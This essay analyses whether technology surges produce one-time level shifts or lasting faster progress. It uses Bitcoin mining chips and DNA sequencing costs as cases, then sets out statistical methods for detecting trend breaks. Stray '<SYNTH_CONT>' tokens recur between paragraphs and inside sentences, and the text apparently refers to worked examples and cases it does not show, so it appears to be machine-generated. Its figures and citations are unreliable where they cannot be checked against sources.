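The companies behind the first dedicated chips were small. ASICMiner, founded by three people in China, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online in August 2012 and had working machines the following February. These companies chose old manufacturing processes and simple designs to be first. Even so, the Avalon was about 440 times as efficient as an ordinary processor. Manufacturers had been making processors with much smaller transistors for years, so nearly all of that gain must have come from specialization.

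### Catching up with chipmaking

After January 2013, a new mining chip had to beat other dedicated chips, and the easiest way was to use a newer process with smaller transistors. Mining companies went from 130 to 16 nanometers by mid-2015. This is nearly six technology cycles, or about twelve years at the two-year pace of the time. Mining companies could move this fast because chip manufacturers had already developed the processes for other customers.

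Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) measured how much of the progress in mining chips came from better transistors in *The Accelerator Wall*. From the first 130-nanometer mining chips to those at 16 nanometers, the hash rate per square millimeter of chip rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and better design for a factor of only 1.7. SHA-256 never changes, so designers soon ran out of new ways to arrange the computation. The main exception was a shortcut called ASICBoost, which gave a one-time gain of 20%.

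CoinDesk foresaw the end of this catch-up in September 2014, when it warned that most miners already used the latest processes and that their progress would slow along with that of all chipmakers. A decade later, Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* still attributed the largest efficiency gains to improvements at TSMC and only small ones to chip design.

These figures give a rough estimate of the one-time gain, separate from continuing progress. Efficiency improved about 41,000-fold between January 2009 and mid-2016, and has since grown by a factor of 1.27 a year. At that rate, it would have improved only sixfold over the first seven and a half years, which leaves a one-time gain of almost 7,000-fold. This estimate may be too high, because chips improved faster before mid-2016 than they have since. If continuing progress in the earlier period was a factor of 1.5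 a year, the one-time gain was still about 2,000-fold.

The steepening was temporary but left a very large level shift. A single trend line through the whole period hides this change in slope. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) fitted one exponential curve to the best machines since 2010 and found that efficiency had doubled about every 10 months. If that rate had continued, the best machine of 2026 would use about 0.2 J/TH, but the SealMiner A4 uses almost fifty times as much.

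Even the recent pace somewhat overstates the improvement in chips, because the best machines now use water cooling. The Antminer S9 used fans, and the most efficient fan-cooled machine in ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026* uses 13.5 J/TH. Between those two machines, efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.22 a year since 2016. Manufacturers had expected to reach 5.5 J/TH by the end of 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, but no machine had done so by May 2026.

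### What the price rises bought

The network's hash rate shows how strongly miners responded to the price. The figures below are Cambridge Judge Business School's year-end estimates.

| Year | Hash rate (exahashes per second) | Growth factor over the year | Price and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.000023 | 2.6 | Reward halves |
| 2013 | 0.010 | 434 | Price peaks at $266 and $1,242 |
| 2014 | 0.31 | 31 | Price falls |
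| 2015 | 0.77 | 2.5 | |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 3.1 | Reward halves |
| 2017 | 14.1 | 5.8 | Price rises steeply |
| 2018 | 41.0 | 2.9 | Price falls |
| 2019 | 97.0 | 2.4 | |
| 2020 | 142.7 | 1.5 | Reward halves, price rises |
| 2021 | 168.2 | 1.2 | Price peaks, China bans mining |
| 2022 | 253.1 | 1.5 | Price falls |
| 2023 | 501.1 | 2.0 | Price recovers |
| 2024 | 795.7 | 1.6 | Reward halves, price rises |

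Some of this growth came from more efficient machines and some from running more of them:

$$\text{hash rate} = \frac{\text{power used}}{\text{energy per hash}}$$

Dividing the growth in hash rate by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in power, a rough measure of how much equipment miners were running. The next table shows this growth, calculated from the best machine of each date, with 700 J/TH used for the 28-nanometer machines of 2014. It also shows the change in the daily value of all new bitcoins, based on year-end prices of about $13 in 2012, $320 in 2014, $960 in 2016, $29,000 in 2020 and $93,000 in 2024, and a price of $58,600 in November 2026.

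| Period | Daily reward in dollars | Hash rate | Efficiency | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–14 | ×24 | ×13,400 | ×71 | ×190 |
| 2014–16 | ×1.5 | ×7.8 | ×7.1 | ×1.1 |
| 2016–20 | ×15 | ×59 | ×3.4 | ×17 |
| 2020–24 | ×1.6 | ×5.6 | ×2.4 | ×2.3 |
| 2024–November 2026 | ×0.6 | ×1.3 | ×1.3 | ×1.0 |

Power use rose most when the reward rose most, and hardly changed when the reward grew little or fell. Efficiency, however, improved 2.7-fold a year from 2014 to 2016, when bitcoin stayed below its 2013 peak, and only 1.36-fold a year from 2016 to 2020, when the reward grew 15-fold. In September 2017, in the middle of a price boom, Taylor still used the previous year's Antminer S9 as an example of a leading machine. The hash rate rose almost sixfold in 2017, so miners must have bought many more machines of existing types.

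The boom of 2013 is the only one that plausibly made the technology improve faster, but it came too late to explain the first dedicated chips. Their makers started work in mid-2012, when a bitcoin cost around $10, and were delivering machines before the first price peak in April 2013. The profits from those machines then attracted venture capital to many new companies, and Taylor counts more than 37 efforts to build mining chips. This competition probably helped mining chips catch up sooner with existing manufacturing processes. But those processes were already cheaper and better than the ones in use, so mining companies would have had good reason to adopt them even if bitcoin's price had been lower.

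After the price rise of 2021, some spending on mining hardware didn't add hash rate. Neumueller cites reports that, after China banned mining, new machines sat in warehouses because data centers elsewhere had no room. Neumueller also estimates that the average machine in use became less efficient as the price climbed, going from about 50 J/TH in October 2020 to nearly 70 J/TH in February 2021, because high revenue made it worthwhile to run old equipment again. The model behind this estimate assumes that miners run whatever is profitable, so the estimate partly reflects that assumption.

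The main weakness of all these calculations is that no one has a register of the machines in use. In a survey by Cambridge Judge Business School covering 48% of the network, miners' machines averaged 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, more than twice the energy per hash of the best machine that year. In late 2012 most miners probably still used graphics chips. If the first row of the table started from those, efficiency would account for a factor of 300 and power for 45. Some companies also kept their best chips for themselves and published nothing about them. Spending on hardware is also unknown. Higher power use is evidence that miners ran more equipment, but not of what they paid for it.

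### Price falls and halvings

The hash rate grew in 2014, 2018 and 2022 even though the price fell sharply in each of those years. Machines ordered during a boom can take months to arrive, and once a miner has paid for one, it makes sense to run it as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. Neumueller used American import records to estimate that new machines could have added about 147 exahashes per second worldwide between March 2022 and March 2023. The network grew by 131 exahashes per second over that period.

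The reward per block has halved four times, from 50 bitcoins in 2009 to 3.125 since April 2024. A halving cuts revenue as much as a 50% fall in price, but miners know years in advance roughly when it will happen, so it should encourage them to replace inefficient machines. But the efficiency of the best machines improved more slowly after each of the last two halvings than in the four years before it. The price also rose in every halving year, so four cases are too few to separate the effect of the halvings from that of the price.

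A longer decline began in November 2025. Difficulty, which measures the average number of attempts needed to mine a block, had fallen 19.9% by summer 2026, the third-deepest drop since miners switched to dedicated chips, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Miners were switching off machines and moving their power supply to AI data centers. Difficulty has since recovered most of the loss, including a 7.61% rise on November 27, 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Chips kept improving during the decline. Bitmain released a 9.5 J/TH machine in January 2026, and Bitdeer released a slightly more efficient one in May, according to ASIC Miner Value's *Miner Comparison*.

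## The fall in DNA sequencing costs after 2007

Laboratories that read DNA made their largest gains by changing technology, as Bitcoin miners did when they switched from one kind of chip to another. The large American sequencing centers replaced a method from the 1970s with one that reads millions of pieces of DNA at once. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of reading a human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of a person's DNA, fell from about $7 million to less than $8,000, while the centers' budgets were shrinking.

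### From one tube per fragment to millions on one surface

The biochemist Fred Sanger developed the older method around 1976. An enzyme copies a piece of DNA many times, using a supply of the four chemical letters, or bases. A few of the bases are altered so that copying stops wherever the enzyme adds one. Each copy stops at one position or another, and together the copies cover every position. In later versions, each of the four altered bases carries a different colored dye. An electric field pulls the copies through a gel, the shortest ones fastest, and the order in which the colors pass a detector gives the sequence.

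Technicians had to grow each fragment separately in bacteria, extract the DNA and run the reaction in its own tube. *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2004 a machine could read 600 to 700 bases at a time for about $1, and that further improvements had become marginal. Random fragments overlap unevenly, so laboratories read each position several times on average, an average called coverage. At sixfold coverage, a human genome takes about 28 million reads of that length.

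In the newer method, called massively parallel sequencing, the fragments sit close together on a flat surface, and an enzyme copies each one into a small cluster. The machine floods the surface with dyed bases that block further copying, so every cluster gains exactly one base. A camera records each cluster's color. The machine then removes the dyes and the blocks and repeats the cycle.

One dose of chemicals is enough for every fragment on the surface. A hundred cycles yield 100 million bases from a million fragments and 100 billion from a billion fragments. Engineers could therefore keep cutting the cost per base for years by packing fragments more densely. In 2001 the largest sequencing centers produced up to 10 million bases a day. By 2017, according to Shendure and colleagues, one graduate student with one machine could produce a trillion bases in two days for a few thousand dollars.

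The new reads were much shorter, at first only about 35 bases. Reads this short are hard to assemble from scratch but fairly easy to match to an already assembled genome.

### What the cost series measures

The best record of sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected figures from the centers it funded. The table uses the version in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. The growth factor refers to the number of genomes a dollar buys.

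| Date | Cost per genome | Yearly growth factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.15 million | 1.53 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 5.5 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | 1.19 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 3.4-fold in six months |
| May 2022 | $525 | 1.14 |

From October 2011 to October 2015, sequencing costs fell by an average factor of 1.58 a year, but two-thirds of the total fall on a logarithmic scale came in the last six months.

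The series counts labor, chemicals, utilities, overhead, initial data processing and the price of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out the cost of developing new methods, checking quality, managing individual projects, and assembling and interpreting a genome.

The series is also an estimate for a hypothetical genome. NHGRI multiplied the average cost of sequencing a million bases over a few months, from any organism, by the size of a human genome and the coverage needed. Real projects could cost more. The dog genome, about as large as a human one, had cost around $30 million by its publication in 2005, while the series' estimate for that October was $13.8 million, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

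The latest data point is weak. In February and May 2022, the centers reported exactly the same cost and the same output, equal to about 23 human genomes. In one quarter of late 2020, they produced more than 500 times as much.

The sudden break in the curve partly reflects how NHGRI compiled its data. Its figures cover only Sanger sequencing up to October 2007 and only massively parallel sequencing from January 2008. 454 Life Sciences sold the first massively parallel machine in 2005, so the break marks when the sequencing centers switched, two or three years after the technology became available.

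Between the reports of October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a base fell 26-fold. The cost of a genome fell only 5.3-fold, because NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from 6 to 30 to make up for the new machines' shorter reads. Over the next three and a half years, using only the new machines, the cost of a genome fell 175-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the new machines accounts for about a quarter of the drop in genome cost between 2007 and 2011, and improvements to those machines account for the rest.

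The later figures are also for a different product. They give the cost of sequencing when a laboratory matches its reads to an existing human genome, not the cost of assembling a new one of the same quality. Part of the saving came from reusing work that the Human Genome Project had already paid for.

### Where the money went

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the first human genome, was an investment surge. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, though this total includes mapping, early technology and the genomes of several other species. Wetterstrand and LoTempio estimate that sequencing the 2001 draft cost about $300 million worldwide and finishing it cost another $150 million. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centers rose from $23.3 million in 1996 to a peak of $199.3 million in 2002.

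The steepest fall in cost came well after that peak. The centers' budgets totaled about $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011, and had fallen to $60 million by 2020. Yet the total number of bases they had produced grew almost 900-fold between October 2007 and October 2011.

These figures fit Wright's law surprisingly well outside the years of the switch. The cost of a base fell 40% with each doubling of the centers' cumulative output, both from 2001 to 2007 and from 2011 to 2022. But the centers' budgets were roughly fixed or shrinking, so they produced more mainly because each base had become cheaper. Treating the 40% as a learning rate would therefore largely reverse cause and effect.

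A separate and much smaller program funded the invention of new methods. In 2004 NHGRI began offering grants to make sequencing 100 times cheaper within five years and another 100 times cheaper five years later, which would bring a genome to about $1,000. NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* lists eleven rounds of awards up to 2014, the last worth $14.5 million. Eleven rounds of that size would total about $160 million, roughly what the sequencing centers received in a year or two around 2007.

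Jeffery Schloss writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the program helped fund versions of virtually all current commercial sequencing technologies. Schloss ran the program, so he is not a neutral judge, but the list of grants supports much of his claim. Of the 67 researchers who received awards up to 2013, 35 had never had money from the National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, and many of them came from physics or engineering.

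The grants started too late to have produced the first machines. The company 454 began selling its machine a year after the program opened. Two Cambridge chemists had founded Solexa in 1998, and its method became the most widely used. Several groups had worked on alternatives to Sanger's method since the 1980s, some of them with earlier NHGRI grants. One such grant, from 1995, supported work on reading DNA as it passes through a tiny pore, an idea that reached the market twenty years later.

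Private investment is harder to total. At least six companies competed to sell new machines between 2005 and 2012. In 2007, Roche bought 454 for about $155 million and Illumina bought Solexa for about $600 million. These prices reflect what the buyers expected to earn, so they show only roughly how much companies invested. Company spending probably rose quickly, and competition surely helped the new machines improve as fast as they did.

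Even so, the fall in cost is better described as a replacement of method than as an investment surge. Public spending on sequencing was falling, the inventions came from modest research budgets over two decades, and the key improvement was a way of sharing chemicals among many DNA fragments. The earlier surge did contribute a reference genome, without which 35-base reads would have been of little use for studying people.

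### Why the fall slowed

From October 2011 to May 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by an average factor of 1.29 a year. The factor was 1.53 in the Sanger years, but Sanger sequencing was slowing down, and its factor from July 2004 to July 2007 was 1.31. Compared with a continuation of the 1.31 trend, the new method produced a lasting cost reduction of about 300-fold. Compared with a continuation of the 1.53 trend, its advantage shrank from about 170-fold in 2011 to 27-fold in 2022, which would mean that some of the gain was progress that came earlier than it otherwise would have. The 1.31 trend seems the fairer baseline, because Sanger machines had few improvements left.

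**Market power.** Illumina's rivals dropped out one after another, and by early 2013 NHGRI had stopped collecting figures for two of them, 454 and SOLiD. For the next two years the cost of a genome stayed between about $4,000 and $6,600. It then fell by two-thirds in a single quarter of 2015, when the centers' figures began to reflect Illumina's ten-machine system, the HiSeq X Ten. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that the chemistry had hardly changed and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. A company facing strong competitors might have offered such a system sooner. But new machines arrive at intervals in competitive markets too, so one flat stretch followed by one drop is weak evidence that a lack of competition delayed the fall in cost.

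The series can't separate the two explanations, because a sequencing center's costs include Illumina's profit. Profit could explain only a limited amount, though. If two-thirds of what laboratories paid Illumina had been profit, selling at cost would have cut their bills at most threefold. Costs would have dropped that far in less than eight months if they had kept falling 5.5-fold a year after 2011. Weak competition may also have slowed research, which would do more harm over a decade than high markups, but that effect is much harder to measure.

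The 5.5-fold yearly improvement most plausibly ended because there were fewer easy gains left. The first parallel machines used only a small part of what the method allowed, so engineers could increase the number of fragments enormously within a few years. However, the camera can't distinguish clusters that are packed too closely, and each additional cycle adds errors that limit the length of a read. Any method that starts far below its potential should improve quickly at first and then slow down, even with several companies competing.

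*The cost of doing sequencing*, a blog post from June 2010, gives an example in which a genome costs $14,710: about $12,500 for the sequencing run, $2,000 for obtaining the sample and $200 for preparing the DNA. A 200-fold improvement in the machine would have cut the cost of the run to about $60, but the genome would still have cost $2,270, about six and a half times less than before, because the other costs would not have changed.

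Such costs explain little of the plateau before 2015, though they matter a great deal to anyone who wants a genome sequenced. NHGRI's series leaves out the analysis of finished data. It includes labor and preparation, but the total fell to $1,363 per genome in July 2015, so these must have cost less than that, and they probably had not cost several thousand dollars a few months earlier. They may matter more now that the total is near $500.

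### New rivals and advertised prices

Competition returned in 2022. GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, reported that the American startup Ultima Genomics had emerged from years of secrecy with almost $600 million in funding and the promise of a $100 genome. Four months later, Illumina announced its NovaSeq X machines and advertised a genome for about $200. The Chinese manufacturer MGI, which patent disputes had kept out of the American market, began selling there at about the same time. According to MGI's *Sequencing and the Human Genome Project*, the company reached a $100 genome in 2020 and now offers up to 50,000 genomes a year for under $100 each.

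Ultima replaces the usual sealed glass slide with an open, spinning silicon wafer. The spinning spreads the chemicals over the wafer and carries it past two fixed cameras. In February 2025, Ultima Genomics (2025) announced a 20% price cut to $0.24 per million reads and advertised an $80 genome. Its newer UG200 machines came out in 2026, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced in October that a wafer with twice the output would lower the price of a genome to $60. The company says one UG200 Ultra can read more than 60,000 genomes a year. At $60 per genome, running it at full capacity would require more than $3.6 million worth of chemicals a year.

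The $60 pays for only the chemicals for the sequencing run, at 30-fold coverage, according to the University of Minnesota Genomics Center. It leaves out the machine, staff, sample preparation and analysis. Customers pay far more; in August 2026, Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public for $599.

Measured sequencing costs took about five years to reach the $1,000 per genome that Illumina advertised in January 2014. MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014) reported the company's announcement. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) pointed out that the figure assumed very high volume for four years and left out electricity, computing and analysis. NHGRI's cost series first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

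| Date | Amount per genome | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | under $1,000 | Illumina's announced cost |
| January 2015 | $3,970 | Production cost at NHGRI's centers |
| May 2022 | $525 | Production cost at NHGRI's centers |
| May 2022 | $100 | Ultima's advertised price |
| February 2025 | $80 | Ultima's advertised price |
| August 2026 | $599 | Human Longevity's retail price |
| October 2026 | $60 | Ultima's advertised price, chemicals only |

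Cheap genomes may also differ in quality. Illumina (2025) says that Ultima measures accuracy on a selection that excludes 4.2% of the genome, and that Illumina's machines make six times fewer single-letter errors than Ultima's on the full standard test. Illumina is a competitor and ran the comparison internally, but the choice of regions affects any comparison of price.

The price cuts since 2022 support the view that Illumina had been charging more than it could have under competition, but they don't amount to a second steep fall. Ultima's advertised price has fallen by a factor of only 1.12 a year since 2022, about the same as NHGRI's measured costs between 2015 and 2022. Ultima had raised several times what NHGRI's grant program probably spent in ten years, but its machines improved on an already mature method, while the earlier grants helped to replace one.

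## How to tell a lasting change of pace from a one-time gain

Whether the fall in sequencing costs was a level shift or partly progress that arrived early depends on which earlier years define the old trend. Every surge involves choices like this one, so it helps to make them in a fixed order:

1. Measure the technology itself, such as the size of a chip's features, rather than its price, since chip prices also moved with profit margins.
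2. Split performance into spending and performance per dollar.
3. Date the start and end of the surge from spending records, before looking at performance.
4. Fit separate trend lines before, during and after the surge, and compare the slope of the last line with that of the first.

People often compare the years after a surge with the surge itself. That comparison can show that the fast period ended, but not whether the technology then improved faster or slower than it had before the surge.

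### One regression with three lines

Segmented regression fits all three lines at once. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of performance in year $t$, and let the surge run from $t_0$ to $t_1$:

$$y_t = a + bt + S_t\,[c + d\,(t-t_0)] + P_t\,[\ell + r\,(t-t_1)] + \varepsilon_t$$

$S_t$ equals 1 during the surge and 0 otherwise, $P_t$ equals 1 after the surge and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The slope before the surge is $b$. The level shift $\ell$ is the height of the new line above the extended old line when the surge ends. The rate change $r$ is the slope after the surge minus $b$.

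A positive $\ell$ means a one-time gain that lasts if $r$ is near zero, while a positive $r$ means a lasting change in the rate of progress. If $\ell$ is positive and $r$ is negative, the surge pulled progress forward, and the old path catches up after $\ell/(-r)$ years. For the laboratory whose supercomputer budget stayed flat after four years of doubling, $\ell$ is 2.39 and $r$ is −0.095, so the old path catches up after about 25 years, as in the worked example.

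The same regression works for log spending and log performance per dollar, and the coefficients from these two regressions add up to those for performance. In the laboratory's case, both $\ell$ and $r$ come entirely from spending. If $r$ were positive for performance per dollar too, the technology itself would be improving faster.

A common mistake is to misread the coefficient on $P_t$ because of how the equation measures time. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the equation. One multiplies $P_t$ by the time since the change, as above, and the other by the time since the start of the data. Both fit the same lines, but in the second version the coefficient on $P_t$ alone measures the gap between the lines at time zero. If the laboratory's surge ended in 2004 and $t$ were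 the calendar year, this coefficient would be 193 instead of 2.39. The mistake is harder to notice when the value is plausible. In data on heart disease in Sicily, Wang and colleagues found that a smoking ban lowered the rate of acute episodes by 0.25 per 1,000, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) of 0.08. The gap at time zero was 0.29 with a standard error of 0.22, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the ban had no clear effect.

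*The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number of time points* notes that each line needs at least two data points. Two points, however, leave no way to judge the error. A short series of records may also not show whether the old path will eventually overtake the record or the technology has stalled for good. If spending collapses after a surge, the record stays flat for years in both cases, and $r$ equals $-b$ until the old path reaches the record.

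### Searching for the date of a break

Sometimes nobody knows when a trend changed. For a known date, the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test in 1960. It compares one line fitted to all the data with separate lines fitted before and after the date:

$$F = \frac{(E_0 - E_1)/k}{E_1/(n-m)}$$

$E_0$ is the sum of squared errors with one line, and $E_1$ is the sum with two. The two-line version has $m$ coefficients, $k$ of which measure the change at the break. The number of data points is $n$. A large $F$ means the break improves the fit by more than chance usually would.

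Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed computing this statistic for every possible date and keeping the largest value. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, the analyst then compares this maximum with the maximum that data without a break would produce. The threshold has to be higher than for a single date because testing many dates makes a large value more likely to occur by chance. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives the thresholds. For one coefficient and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 3.79 at a fixed date in the middle of the series and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70%. The estimated change therefore has to be nearly three standard errors from zero instead of two. An analyst who searched for the date but used the lower threshold would find a break in about a third of series that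 have none.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a technology, the simplest version uses yearly growth in log performance, because a change of slope then becomes a change in average growth. The procedure, as Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, describe it, has four steps:

1. Choose a maximum number of breaks, usually five, and a minimum length for each segment, usually 15% of the data.
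2. Test for no breaks against one or more, using the best-fitting set of dates for each number of breaks. If the result is below the threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the data at the best single date and search each part for another break.
4. Keep splitting until no further break passes or the maximum is reached.

Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when allowing up to five breaks. They also recommend replacing the published thresholds with simulated ones. To simulate them, the analyst fits a model without breaks, randomly flips the signs of its errors to create hundreds of artificial series, and runs the same search on each.

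The simulation can change the conclusion even with much more data than is available for most technologies. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested a forecasting model of American economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The published formula gave a 0.8% probability of a break as strong as the one in the data if nothing had changed, while the simulation gave 10.6%.

The minimum segment length also makes these tests unsuitable for very recent changes. In a 20-year series, they cannot locate a break in the last three years, which is when a break in an AI capability series might have occurred.

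Estimating the date of a change from the data also makes the later slope look more certain than it is. Elliott and Müller (2008) calculate in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* that if an analyst treats the estimated date as known, a test of the new slope with a nominal 5% error rate can be wrong more than 20% of the time. Dates from spending records avoid this problem, but they can still be wrong for the technology because new factories and research take years to have an effect. It is therefore worth checking whether the result holds if each date is moved by a year or two.

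### How long to wait after a surge

Suppose performance has yearly errors of 0.2 log units, or roughly 20%, around a straight trend. If each year's error is independent of the others, the standard error of a slope fitted to $n$ yearly points is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

If the errors are independent from year to year, the standard error of the slope falls quickly as $n$ grows, because points spread over a longer period constrain the slope more tightly. But the errors may accumulate, as in a random walk. The best estimate of the slope is then the average yearly change, and its standard error, $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, falls much more slowly.

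| Years of data after the surge | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.011 | 0.050 |

Suppose the true slope has risen by 0.1, for example because the growth factor went from 1.30 to 1.44. After four years, the change is about one standard error whether the errors are independent or accumulate, which is too small to distinguish from luck. After eight years, it is more than three standard errors if the errors are independent, but only 1.4 if they accumulate.

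To have an even chance of passing the usual threshold of about two standard errors, an analyst needs six years of data after the surge if the errors are independent and 16 if they follow a random walk. If the analyst must also search for the date when the slope changed, the threshold is higher and the figures rise to roughly eight and 35 years. These figures assume that the old slope is known exactly. If the record before the surge is only as long as the record after it, a random walk requires about 31 years on each side, even when the date is known.

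Larger changes show up much sooner. When DNA sequencing costs began to fall 5.5-fold a year, the slope rose by 1.4. In a random walk with these errors, that increase is 14 standard errors after only four years. Moderate changes are harder to detect, even though they would matter a great deal over decades.

Economists have faced the same delay with productivity. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated a country whose output per worker normally grows 1.4% a year. A doubling of that rate had an even chance of being detected after about six quarters, and a 50% increase in the rate after about five years. American productivity growth sped up around 1995, but economists' estimates of its long-run rate hardly moved until 1999.

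Early evidence can also disappear. Canadian data showed strong signs of a break in early 1999 until a revision of the national accounts removed them in May 2002. Many of the other apparent breaks appeared during recessions and faded when growth recovered. But some early findings hold up. Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) used more than 50 years of monthly data to argue that productivity growth in American manufacturing had changed. Van Norden's simulation of the test raised the estimated probability of getting such a result by chance from 0.16% to 0.97%, which is still low.

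### Do technologies follow a random walk?

The waiting time depends so much on the type of error that it matters which type real technologies have. Farmer and Lafond's comparison of cost forecasts favored the random walk. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ of typical size $K$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

A forecast extends the average change of the past $m$ years. When it looks $\tau$ years ahead, its typical error is about

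$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The $\tau$ under the root comes from future shocks. The other term comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on six years of data, and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but they were larger than independent shocks could explain. The model fitted well when it assumed that part of each year's shock carried over into the next. With the best-fitting amount of carryover, detecting a slope change of 0.1 would take nearly 30 years instead of 16.

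Longer histories also gave better forecasts, as expected if slopes rarely change. But such short series could have hidden a slow drift in the slopes. Boldea and Hall add that a random walk is easy to confuse with a broken trend, since accumulated random shocks can look like a new slope for years.

The size of the shocks, $K$, ranges from 0.15 for solar modules to 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for DRAM memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. These fluctuations are another reason to avoid prices when a direct measure exists. The move from three-year to two-year chip generations steepened the trend by about 0.12. With 24 years of transistor prices before the change and 21 after it, the standard error would be 0.07, so the change would be less than two standard errors. The change is much easier to see in the dates when new chipmaking equipment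 came into use.

The formula can also show whether a surge's gain is too large to be luck. Commercial fiber capacity grew about 30% a year for 15 years before the telecom boom. Technologies that improve at that rate typically have a $K$ of about 0.22. After five years, luck alone would usually leave capacity within a factor of 3 of the old path, or about 4.4 if shocks carry over. The actual gain was more than eightfold, so a level shift is clear, even though this $K$ comes from data on costs rather than capacity.

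The slope after the crash is less certain. It was 0.03 lower than before the boom, but with about ten years of data its standard error would be at least 0.07. The figures are consistent with either an unchanged pace or one that had slowed by 0.1.

### Choosing dates and cases after the fact

If people pick a surge because the chart looks steep, a slowdown afterward is almost guaranteed. Suppose a technology grows by a factor of 1.30 a year for 40 years, with random-walk shocks of 0.2, and its history is divided into eight five-year periods. By luck alone, the fastest period will typically show growth of around 1.48 a year. The next period will usually look like the end of a boom, although the underlying pace never changed. Using spending records to identify surges only partly avoids this problem, because investors are attracted to technologies that have just had a few good years.

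The choice of technologies creates a similar bias. Apollo is famous partly because nobody matched its rocket for decades. A surge that led to steady progress is less memorable, and one that achieved nothing may leave no performance data, so we can't learn how often surges end in a stall by counting well-known cases. An unbiased sample would start from a list of spending increases and include every technology on it, whatever happened next.

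No such list seems to exist, but AI Impacts' survey of sudden jumps in 37 trends is at least less tied to stories of boom and bust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly advanced some measure in one step by more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and another five that advanced one by 10 to 100 years. About a third of the trends contain at least one of the larger jumps.

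That share is probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) began its survey with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, and warns against treating the results as a frequency for arbitrary trends. A follow-up on LessWrong, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had seen a big jump. It assumed that a third of these would pass a stricter check like AI Impacts', which would make the share 8%.

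Even among trends that people suspected of jumping, most had no jump equal to a century of progress. This gives some support to using the old trend as a baseline. But the survey includes little about spending, and it covers sudden jumps rather than changes of slope. The telecom boom put fiber capacity about eight years ahead of its old trend, but this happened through five years of steady growth, so it would not count as a jump of even ten years.

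### Physical limits and missing comparisons

A technology can reach a physical limit just as the money runs out, as optical fiber did around the time of the telecom crash. The order of events sometimes helps to show which one slowed progress. If progress slows while money is still plentiful, as it did in the laboratory records for fiber, a limit is the more likely cause. If performance per dollar improves at the same pace until spending falls, and only then improves more slowly, lack of money is more likely. This pattern isn't conclusive, since investors may leave because they expect a limit that has not yet affected the figures.

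Knowing what would have happened without the surge is harder still. Extending the old trend gives only a guess, and a poor one if the old method was nearly exhausted, as Sanger sequencing was. A similar technology or place that did not receive the money gives a better comparison. The analyst can subtract the change in its rate of improvement from the change in the funded technology's rate, which removes the effects of anything that influenced both, such as a recession or better computers.

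A comparison can be distorted if the surge draws scientists away from other fields, as wartime radar research did. Inventions also spread, so a rival country may benefit from research it did not pay for, which makes the measured effect too small. Comparing two technologies also adds noise. If both follow random walks with equally large shocks, detecting a given difference takes twice as many years as it would with one technology alone.

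### The historical cases classified

The table gives slopes in natural log units per year, so a slope of 0.10 means growth of about 10.5% a year. Only four of the eight cases have a usable trend both before and after the fast period. Bitcoin mining hardware did not exist before its boom, the supercomputer list begins after machines had started growing, and wartime factories stopped making most of their products.

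The last two columns give confidence in the pattern separately from confidence that extra spending caused the fast progress, because data can clearly show that a trend bent without showing why. For example, work on the faster chip generations began before the investment boom.

| Case and measure | Slope before | Slope after | What followed | Confidence in the pattern | Confidence that spending caused the fast progress |
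|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, speed of the 500th machine | No data | About 0.3 | Return to the path of Moore's law | Medium | Low, because the list has no prices |
| Wartime manufacturing, unit cost | No data | No data | Lower costs, mostly lost when products were discontinued | Medium | Medium |
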